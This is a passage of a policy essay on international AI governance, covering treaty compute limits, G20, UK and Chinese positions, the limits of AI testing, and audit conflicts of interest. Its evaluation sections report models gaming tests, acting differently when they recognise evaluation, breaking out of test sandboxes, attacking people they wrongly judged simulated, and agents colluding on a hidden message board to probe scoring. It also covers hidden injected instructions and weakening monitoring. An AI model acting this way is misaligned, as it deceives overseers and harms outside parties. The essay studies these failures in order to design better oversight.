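MIRI's limits would go out of date, as would the thresholds in the certification scheme. At the rate MIRI cites, a threefold drop each year, the limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 10^22 after four years. The draft allows its members to change the limits without negotiating a new treaty. But an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must agree on proactive decisions, and either country can veto the technical body. A country that benefited from an outdated limit could refuse to lower it. It would be better for the limit to fall on a fixed schedule unless both countries voted to stop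 it.

No schedule can solve the detection problem, however. Sixteen H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers, could reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days. MIRI would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. To check on them, it would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 types of mechanism for this purpose. Watching scientists is much more troubling than counting chips, and a government could easily turn it against people it disliked.

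### Concentrated power

MIRI acknowledges that its plan could help authoritarian governments, but argues that the present course is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This reply is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't will see two governments gaining new powers over everyone else's computing to prevent something that might never happen.

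The council's membership makes this worse. B would have no vote at first, though the draft allows other countries to join later. The council also approves short-notice inspections by consensus, so the United States and China each seem able to block inspections of their own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own satellites and spies, as it does now.

Baker and colleagues suggest two useful limits: inspectors would monitor only very large uses of computing, and several parties would have to approve any use of a verification device to enforce the rules. The second limit is important because some proposed chips would stop working unless an authority kept renewing their licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many countries would reject chips that others could shut off. An agency on the IAEA model would not have this power. It could report that a country had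 broken the rules, and other governments would decide how to respond.

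## The case against binding international rules, and where the United States and China stand

Many governments and companies oppose binding international rules far milder than MIRI's. At a G20 meeting in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that regulators should deal with "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. Ministers at the same meeting, including those from the United States and China, agreed that each country should develop its own policies.

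### A young science

Opponents argue that nobody yet knows enough about AI safety to set rules for it in a treaty. Compute thresholds proposed in 2023 are already going out of date, and a treaty is much harder to amend than a company's policy. The heads of AISI, which tests AI models, wrote to the British prime minister on 29 November that there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model always behaves as its developers want, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). No developer could therefore comply with a treaty that required proof that its models were safe.

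But a treaty could leave out the tests and still impose useful duties. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of a legal right to examine models, of compulsory incident reporting and of a power to stop a dangerous system. A government could fill all three without settling how to measure safety. Technical limits could go in an annex that members change by vote. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets governments tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty.

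Waiting has risks too. The AISI letter, part of which Prime Minister Andy Burnham read to MPs, also warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it described this as highly uncertain (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Huang's rule works well for acne prescriptions, where a regulator can learn from the first few mistakes, but badly for an engineered virus, because the first actual harm could be a pandemic.

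### A shared mistake

Common rules can also spread an error to every country that adopts them. Suppose three countries each design a test for the same dangerous fault, and each test has a 20% chance of missing it. The chance that all three miss the fault is 0.8% if the tests fail independently, but 20% if the countries all use the same test. The international Basel banking rules had a similar effect before the 2008 financial crisis. They let banks hold less capital against mortgages and highly rated securities, which encouraged banks in many countries to buy similar assets.

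This is a good argument against relying on a single test, but a weaker one against a common duty to undergo testing. An agreement could require two assessors with different methods and let any country add its own tests. National rules are also less independent than the calculation requires, since CSIS found that the same experts and companies had worked on many of them. If country B has no testers, its chance of missing the fault is 100%.

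### Costs for small firms

Compliance costs burden small firms most. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost at least $1 million, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, but 20% for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. Large developers can also afford to lobby over the details of the rules, and may welcome rules that keep competitors out.

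Legislators often respond with a size threshold, such as the $500 million in revenue at which most of California's duties begin. This spares start-ups, but it also exempts a small firm that trains a dangerous model, and such a case becomes more likely as training gets cheaper. It would be better to base the duty on what the model can do and help small firms pay for the audit.

Separate national rules can be even harder on small firms. If ten countries each required their own $1 million audit, the start-up would spend twice its revenue on audits, whereas it might pay only once under a common standard. The G20 ministers also want to reduce duplicate testing, although they hope to do it by using AI to compare countries' standards and test data.

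### National experiments

Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and argue that most of the world is building domestic solutions to shared AI problems. Opponents of common rules think this variety is useful because governments can compare how different rules work, which they couldn't do if every country had to follow the same one. Utah, for example, can try AI prescribing on a few hundred acne patients, and other governments can copy it or learn from its mistakes.

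The argument is convincing for products whose mistakes stay in one place, such as the triage assistant, but less convincing for frontier models. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 and New York will not, but the results will be harder to compare because the same few developers operate in both states, so an audit for Illinois will affect the models that New Yorkers use. And if one country allows the release of dangerous open weights, every other country is exposed to the risks.

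Governments also need comparable records to learn from one another, but few have the stable incident reporting that Qiao and colleagues looked for. A binding duty to report serious incidents in a common format would make national experiments more informative, and each country could still choose its other rules.

### Giving up an advantage

Governments also worry that a rival will sign an agreement and then cheat. A government that slowed its own developers while a rival secretly pressed ahead could be at a disadvantage for decades, because the possible gains from AI are very large. Elon Musk told the G20 meeting that AI could expand the global economy by 20% to 30%, and a country that led in AI might also gain military power.

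Whether a country gains from keeping to a limit depends on how likely its rival is to cheat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the country gains 2 points compared with having no limit if its rival also keeps to it, and loses 6 points if the rival secretly breaks it. Let *q* be the probability of a secret breach. The expected value of keeping to the limit is 2(1 − *q*) − 6*q*, or 2 − 8*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below 25%. The country expects to gain 1.2 points if *q* is 10% and to lose 1.2 points if *q* is 40%.

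So the fear of cheating justifies rejecting an agreement without inspections, but not every agreement. Inspections that cut the risk from 40% to 10% would make this agreement worth keeping. Whether inspections could achieve that depends on what the agreement limits, because a huge data centre is much easier to find than a site with 1,000 chips. Some duties would also give a cheating rival little advantage. For example, promptly reporting accidents would hardly reduce an American developer's lead over China.

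### What the G20 ministers accepted

On 2 September 2026, ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed the G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement. Getting the United States and China to accept the same text was an achievement. In November 2025, G20 leaders had adopted a declaration covering AI without the United States, according to Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. China's agreement was not assured either, since it accepted only part of a separate statement from G20 finance ministers, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026).

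The ministers call on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, while leaving room for international discussions. They also endorse the Carolina Principles, under which governments would invest in research, help products reach the market and apply existing rules for each sector where appropriate.

*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House official as saying that Washington would press the G20 not to create new AI oversight bodies. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the accord's principles include this advice, but the ministers' published statement is milder. It does not mention new regulators, and it would focus new regulation on problems that existing rules cannot address. A government that wanted a frontier AI regulator could argue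 that frontier AI poses such a problem.

Regulating by sector suits the triage assistant, because B's health regulator understands the consequences of a missed stroke. It does not suit the general-purpose model underneath, because regulators of hospitals, banks and schools would each see some of the model's effects, but none would be responsible for examining the model itself.

On standards, the ministers want to avoid unnecessary obstacles to trade and to improve the science of measuring AI. They add that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. A hospital can choose well only if it has reliable evidence about how the products perform, but the ministers do not ask companies to let outsiders check their safety claims, or countries to let outsiders check their regulators. The statement is non-binding, and G20 leaders are due to consider formally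 adopting the principles in Miami later in December.

### The September call and the United Nations

Later in September, 20 countries and the EU called for advanced AI to remain under human control and for talks about an international institution that could help set common standards (El Khyat, 2026, *World leaders want AI to remain under human control*). El Khyat names Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the supporters, but not the United States or China. Germany, Canada and Australia had accepted the ministerial statement as G20 members only weeks before, so they evidently think a country can discuss a common institution and still keep its sovereignty.

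The UN already has two forums, which the General Assembly set up in 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who will assess the evidence without prescribing policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

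The panel could help answer the objection that the science is too young, because governments that agree on the evidence will find it easier to agree on a test. The Dialogue lets countries without frontier developers take part in the debate, but neither body can inspect a company or delay a release.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. In September he had suggested that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its ties with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he proposed four guardrails, which Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

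- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Only the third guardrail concerns outside checking. Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies, but the phrase "can check" does not specify whether they would have a right to enter or would need an invitation, as METR does at Anthropic. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the report on gaps in British rules, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the companies would accept the principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies and that some people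 in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. That is encouraging, but it falls far short of an agreement by the companies to open their records.

AISI is due to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the Miami summit. Governments would then have about eleven months after that summit, until the British summit in November 2027, to agree on a text. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) stresses that the Compact is still a proposal that Burnham is asking other governments to support.

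Enikos, a Greek news site relaying a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and disagreements within the British side, and expects the short timetable to make consensus very hard to reach. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had found in October that the British government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. A "coalition of the willing", as Enikos also calls the plan, would be easier to form, but without the United States and China it would leave out the governments with direct power over most frontier developers.

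Britain's AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. But AISI still depends on companies' cooperation because it has no legal right to examine their models.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. The reverse order seems better, because a British law giving AISI a right of access would show other governments exactly what the third guardrail meant, and Britain could pass it without their consent.

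### The American position

In early December, American policy did not require companies to meet an international standard. The White House Accord promises outside auditors, but it gives other governments no right to choose an auditor or read a confidential report.

The administration's view may still change. Stanciuc reports that Trump has acknowledged some of the risks of AI while calling existential warnings a "HOAX". Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, described an administration divided at home even as it asked other countries to follow its lead. Burnham presumably chose the word "guardrails", which he credited to Trump, to make the Compact easier for Washington to accept.

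Trump also had a chance to discuss the subject with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda before they met, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Afterwards, Jeffrey Prescott wrote in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that Washington, Beijing and the AI industry had chosen "ceremony over action".

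Even a president who wanted a treaty would need two thirds of the Senate to approve it. The United States has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention but has not ratified it, so an American signature on the Compact would be weak evidence of a lasting commitment.

### The Chinese position

China supports a larger role for international bodies than the United States does. At Chapel Hill, its vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, called for international AI standards with the UN as the main channel for setting them, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Jiang also repeated Xi's call for a global framework with broad consensus. In 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to help countries coordinate policies and standards and share the benefits of AI, none of which would require inspections.

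China is also planning stricter rules at home. On 3 November its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). These standards could apply to training and internal use, which China's filing rules for public services mostly do not cover. They would still be national standards, and Chinese officials would presumably check compliance.

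Later that month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay weakens the claim that Chinese leaders would never take such risks seriously, but it does not commit the government to any limits or inspections.

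Qiao and colleagues come closer to endorsing outside checks. Their report, from a Chinese-led programme, recommends that countries coordinate verification so that they can check, compare and track companies' safety commitments. Contributors came from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, as well as Cambridge University and BSI. Qiao and colleagues state that they do not represent any country's position, so the report shows that influential Chinese experts can discuss verification openly, but not that Beijing would admit foreign evaluators.

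China's support for open-source AI makes checking before release especially important. At the G20 meeting, Jiang called openness a way to narrow the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it. Openness benefits a country like B, but a developer cannot recall published weights if an evaluator later finds a serious fault.

### What would show acceptance of a binding standard

The next year will probably bring more summits and signatures, some of which will mean much more than others.

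| Event | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Leaders adopt the Carolina Principles in Miami | Support for national policymaking |
| The United States and China sign a Compact under which experts "can" check developers | Agreement on a principle, with access still undecided |
| Both accept a common deadline for reporting serious incidents | Acceptance of a duty, though each government might judge its own compliance |
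| Either lets evaluators chosen by an outside body test an unreleased model and publish the result | Acceptance of outside checking, at least for that model |
| Either makes it illegal to release a model that fails such a test | Acceptance of a binding standard |

The most convincing event would be a delayed release. If an international team found that an American model failed an agreed test on biological weapons, and the US government blocked its release until the developer fixed the fault, Washington would have given up a commercial advantage because of a finding it did not control. China would show the same willingness by holding back a model from a company such as Moonshot AI after a similar finding.

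An early sign from the United States would be a law that gave such a team a right of access and exempted its members from export controls, since the June 2026 order would have kept foreign evaluators away from Anthropic's models. An early sign from China would be permission for foreign evaluators to test a model before its developer published the weights. Either government could later withdraw, as North Korea did from the NPT, so the agreement would also need a penalty for leaving, such as losing access to other members' markets or chips.

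## Can present tests support the claims made?

A government that delays a release because a model failed an agreed test assumes that the result predicts how the model would behave in use, as does a hospital that buys an assistant because it passed. Auditors, certifiers, regulators and international inspectors all depend on this assumption, which is safer for some claims than for others. Tests can already show how often the triage assistant recognises a stroke, but they are much worse at showing that a frontier model will behave well when nobody is testing it.

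### What a test result depends on

A test needs construct validity, meaning that it measures what its name suggests. The vendor's test on 4,000 records measures how well the assistant spots strokes, so a certificate headed "triage" would overstate what was tested. A model can also score well without having the ability being tested. UK AISI found in July 2026 that models cheat in its capability tests, and it treats the rates it detected as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. In one case, a configuration mistake had made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems.

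Other people have to be able to repeat the test and get a similar result. With 4,000 records, a score of 97% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so the assistant clearly beats the 95% standard. But if the vendor kept adjusting its instructions to the model while watching the score on those same records, the 97% would partly reflect that tuning. The usual remedy is to set some records aside for the final test. With 1,000 set aside, the margin would be about one point, so a score of 97% would still pass but 96% would be inconclusive.

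The tested system also has to match the one people use, including its instructions, tools and filters. The choice of cloud provider matters too, because providers can serve the same model with noticeably different capabilities.

### The network of government testers

Nine countries and the EU are trying to agree on how to test AI well. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

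The network's new name leaves out "safety", and members have their own reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence" among the American aims. China is not a member, so a global standard built on the network's methods would start without China's agreement.

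UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of agreement that the members published in February 2026. Evaluators should state their objective before they start, and decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check the records of test runs for faults, and estimate the uncertainty in their results. They should report each evaluation separately, write headline findings that non-specialists can follow, and consider different languages and cultures. A certifier could check most of this today. But none of the eight practices requires anyone to decide what score is good enough.

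The members also listed five open questions, each of which would cause trouble for a shared standard.

| Open question | Why it matters for a shared standard |
|---|---|
| Should a test start from a theory of how the measured ability leads to harm? | Without one, two countries can agree on a score and disagree about whether it is dangerous |
| What should evaluators do first when money and time are short? | A certificate from a country that ran only the cheap tests may look like any other |
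| What should evaluators keep secret? | Country B cannot repeat a weapons test if country A withholds the questions |
| How flexible should report templates be? | Loose templates make results hard to compare, and strict ones may not suit every test |
| How should evaluators test whole systems, and not only models? | Hospitals use systems |

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members have since published answers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing systems in realistic environments. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except for details that would help people misuse a model or let developers train on the test. France's advised evaluators to start by asking which decision the result will inform. The papers are useful, but each gives one institute's view.

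The network's first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, followed in July 2026. It covers existing computer-graded tests, mostly of what a model can do. It recommends that evaluators compare a sample of the computer's grades with human judgements, run each question several times, and record the model version, provider and settings. It also recommends that they compare their results with the developer's, since a large difference may mean they tested a degraded copy of the model.

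The document does not cover AI agents, safeguards, how much a model helps people with a task, how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. Anthropic's claims about novel weapons and misalignment in Mythos 5.2 depend heavily on these subjects. International agreement has therefore progressed furthest on tests that contribute relatively little to the claims people worry about most. The network plans to cover agents next.

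### What the joint tests found

The members have also run tests together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes an exercise that tested chat models in languages from Cantonese to Telugu. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest joint exercise so far, which tested agents. Every member except the United States took part in it, and the aim was more to learn how to test agents than to rank the models.

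Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the request was openly harmful, and in others a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. The larger model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one 14% to 35%. Humans and two other models graded the results. The model graders disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, usually because the models were too lenient.

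With 156 tasks and a single run in each language, these scores have a margin of error of about seven or eight points, so some of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

A certificate based on a safety score may reward a model for being less capable. On sensitive information, the smaller model scored eight points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results thinks the model was worse at following the hidden malicious instructions rather than more careful. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

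Britain led the cybersecurity work, in which British, Australian and EU testers gave two open models ten attempts at each task. On a benchmark of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 39. Testers who each ran these tasks once would therefore have got somewhat different scores. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so a standard could reasonably require five.

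Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, also appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Readers of a certificate that rates a model as bad at hacking need to know that the test worked.

Taking part in a joint test does not give a country the means to run its own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that in the network's three published exercises, the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks and translated material into Kiswahili for the agent exercise, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. Country B could easily end up in the same position. Its doctors might write excellent test cases about how local patients describe a stroke, and then have to ask a laboratory in Country A to run them.

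### Models that recognise tests

Recent models often notice when they may be in a test. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. The figure is from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), as reported by ifeng. Chinese models' awareness of tests rose from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026).

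A model may consider whether it is being tested without letting that affect its choices. According to cheema, such awareness shaped a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt told it that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the same line barely changed the rate, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

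*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results a great deal, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. So a model that recognises a test may look safer or more dangerous than it is, partly depending on what it guesses the testers want.

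Even specialists with good access struggle to separate the effects of better training from those of test awareness. When investigators followed up the July incident in AISI's cybersecurity tests, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which effect explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A certifier with less access than either would be unlikely to settle the question.

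Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

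A pass is therefore weaker support for a certificate than it seems. Suppose a standard allowed cheating in at most 10% of runs. On peralice's figures, Fable 5.2 would pass if something in the test revealed that it was a test, and fail if nothing did. Running the recognisable test a thousand more times would only measure the 7% cheating rate more precisely. The network's guidance asks evaluators to report any awareness of being tested that a model puts into words, but warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

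The triage vendor can avoid this problem by running the assistant on real patients while nurses make the decisions without seeing its proposals. The model's inputs then look the same as in ordinary use. Nobody can safely use this method to test whether a model would help with a biological weapon.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation OpenAI was running. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

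Apollo Research points out that a check at release would have come too late. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's July incident as one of several that occurred during evaluations across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and rethought their design. By the start of October it could resume most of its evaluation work. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published later that month, says that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

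An assurance scheme for frontier models needs a check before a developer gives a new model tools and a network connection. The check can examine the test environment but cannot rely on knowing how the model behaves, because the developer has not yet run the tests that would show this. An outside engineer can confirm that the test computers have no route to the internet, that agents cannot reach one another, and that somebody can stop a run. These are ordinary computer security questions, and they are much easier to answer than whether the model is trustworthy.

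The check at release would still be useful, because release exposes far more people to the model and lets strangers try to misuse it. A developer would also need to repeat the early check as its models improved, since a barrier that contained one model might not contain the next.

### When an assurance expires

Once the developer updates the model, the vendor's 97% figure applies only to an old version of the assistant. The new version may be better or worse at spotting strokes, and nobody will know which without repeating the test.

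New tools cause a different problem, because they can create dangers that the old test doesn't cover. Suppose the vendor lets the assistant read referral letters and book scans. Its ranking of patients might not change, and it might score 97% again on the stroke test. But a letter could contain a hidden instruction, as the files in the joint test did, and the assistant could now follow it by booking or cancelling scans. The vendor would need a new test to check for this.

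An assurance could lapse automatically, as Brundage and colleagues want, only if the certificate named the model version, the tools, the provider and the main settings. Renewal could be cheap for the triage assistant, because a computer could run it on the 4,000 records overnight and compare its answers with the known diagnoses. Exercises with human teams, such as those Anthropic used for novel weapons, are too slow and expensive to repeat after every small update. A standard for frontier models could require quick automatic tests after each update and a full assessment when the scores moved by more than an agreed amount. It would also need to require a full assessment at fixed intervals, to find changes that the quick tests did not measure.

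Tests become less useful over time. Questions can leak into a model's training data, which raises its score without improving the ability being tested. A test also can't separate the best models once they all score near the top. A shared standard would need somebody to replace its tests regularly and keep the new ones private.

### Margins, staged release and monitoring

Other fields certify products without being certain about them. Aircraft rules require a structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Drug regulators approve medicines after trials too small to reveal very rare side effects, and then watch for those effects in patients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for a similar approach to AI, in which testing before release remains necessary but assurance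 relies more on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to withhold certificates until the science is complete. It works well for the triage assistant, because a regulator could require 97% in the test to be reasonably sure of 95% in use, and nurses would notice many of the errors during a staged release.

Safety margins are harder to set for frontier models' behaviour than for aircraft. Aircraft engineers can choose a safety factor of 1.5 because they know roughly how much loads and materials vary. Nobody knows how far a model's behaviour in use will differ from its behaviour in tests. In peralice's experiment, one added line changed the cheating rate by 27 percentage points for one model and by 4 for its predecessor. A standard that allows a rate of at most 10% cannot include a 27-point margin.

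Monitoring is also becoming less dependable. Developers often monitor an AI model by having another model read its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A regulator that accepted less thorough testing in return for strong monitoring would have to keep checking that the monitoring still worked.

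### What tests can support now

| Claim | Support from tests in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| This version of the assistant puts at least 95% of stroke patients at these hospitals in the most urgent group | Strong, if the records are typical and the vendor did not tune the assistant on them |
| This model can carry out a particular cyberattack | Strong; one genuine success is enough |
| This model sometimes ignores limits on what it may do | Strong, once testers have seen it happen |
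| This model is better than the last one at tasks with checkable answers | Fairly strong, if both took the same tests under suitable settings |
| This model cannot help with a novel weapon | Weak to moderate; the testers may have missed a better method, or the model may have held back |
| This model will behave well in ordinary use | Weak, especially if it recognises the tests |
| The risk of a catastrophe is low | Weak from tests alone; the claim also depends on safeguards, monitoring and judgement |

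In its findings on Mythos 5.2, METR was firmer about verifiable tasks than about whether the model could fully automate AI research. A certificate could preserve that difference by listing measured results separately from expert judgements and giving the reasons for each judgement.

The best-supported claims about frontier models in the table are mostly about what a model can do or has done wrong, and the least supported are about what it can't or won't do. A regulator can therefore be more confident in stopping a release after a test shows danger than in approving one after a test shows none. An international standard could begin by barring release after certain failures, which would not require governments to agree that any model is safe.

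## Do auditors paid by the company report what they find?

A rule that bars release after a failed test works only if the tester reports the failure. Suppose a laboratory in country A finds that the triage assistant puts 94% of stroke patients in the most urgent group, one point below the standard. If the laboratory reports this, the vendor loses its sales in country B and may take its next product to another laboratory. The laboratory could keep the customer by leaving out a few records of patients the assistant missed and reporting 95%, and probably nobody in B would find out.

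This conflict of interest exists wherever the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, which is nearly everywhere. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of. One of their examples is ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. Companies also hire the auditors who certify them under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management. Making an audit compulsory doesn't remove the conflict. Where EU law requires an outside assessment, as it does for many medical devices and a few kinds of AI system, the manufacturer usually picks an approved assessor and pays its fees. Developers will also pay for the audits that Illinois requires from 2028.

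An outside auditor paid by the company may still be better than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest compared with purely internal review. It is hard to measure how much the remaining conflict distorts reports, because somebody has to repeat the auditor's work. Duflo and colleagues repeated audits of factories in India.

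### The Gujarat trial

The state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Audit teams had to recertify every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The average price was suspiciously low, at about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

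Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, starting in 2009. It covered 473 plants, and they chose about half at random for a new system with four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers gave each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- Central payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Re-checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
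- Bonuses: in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

| | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
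| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checkers' readings for the same particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checkers found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more violations at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms.

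The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. For oxygen demand, which indicates organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, from an average of 191. The legal limit was 30. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is probably because the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from honest audits. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above it.

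Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The trial was also short, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

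Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks as permanent policy in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study.

### What carries over to AI

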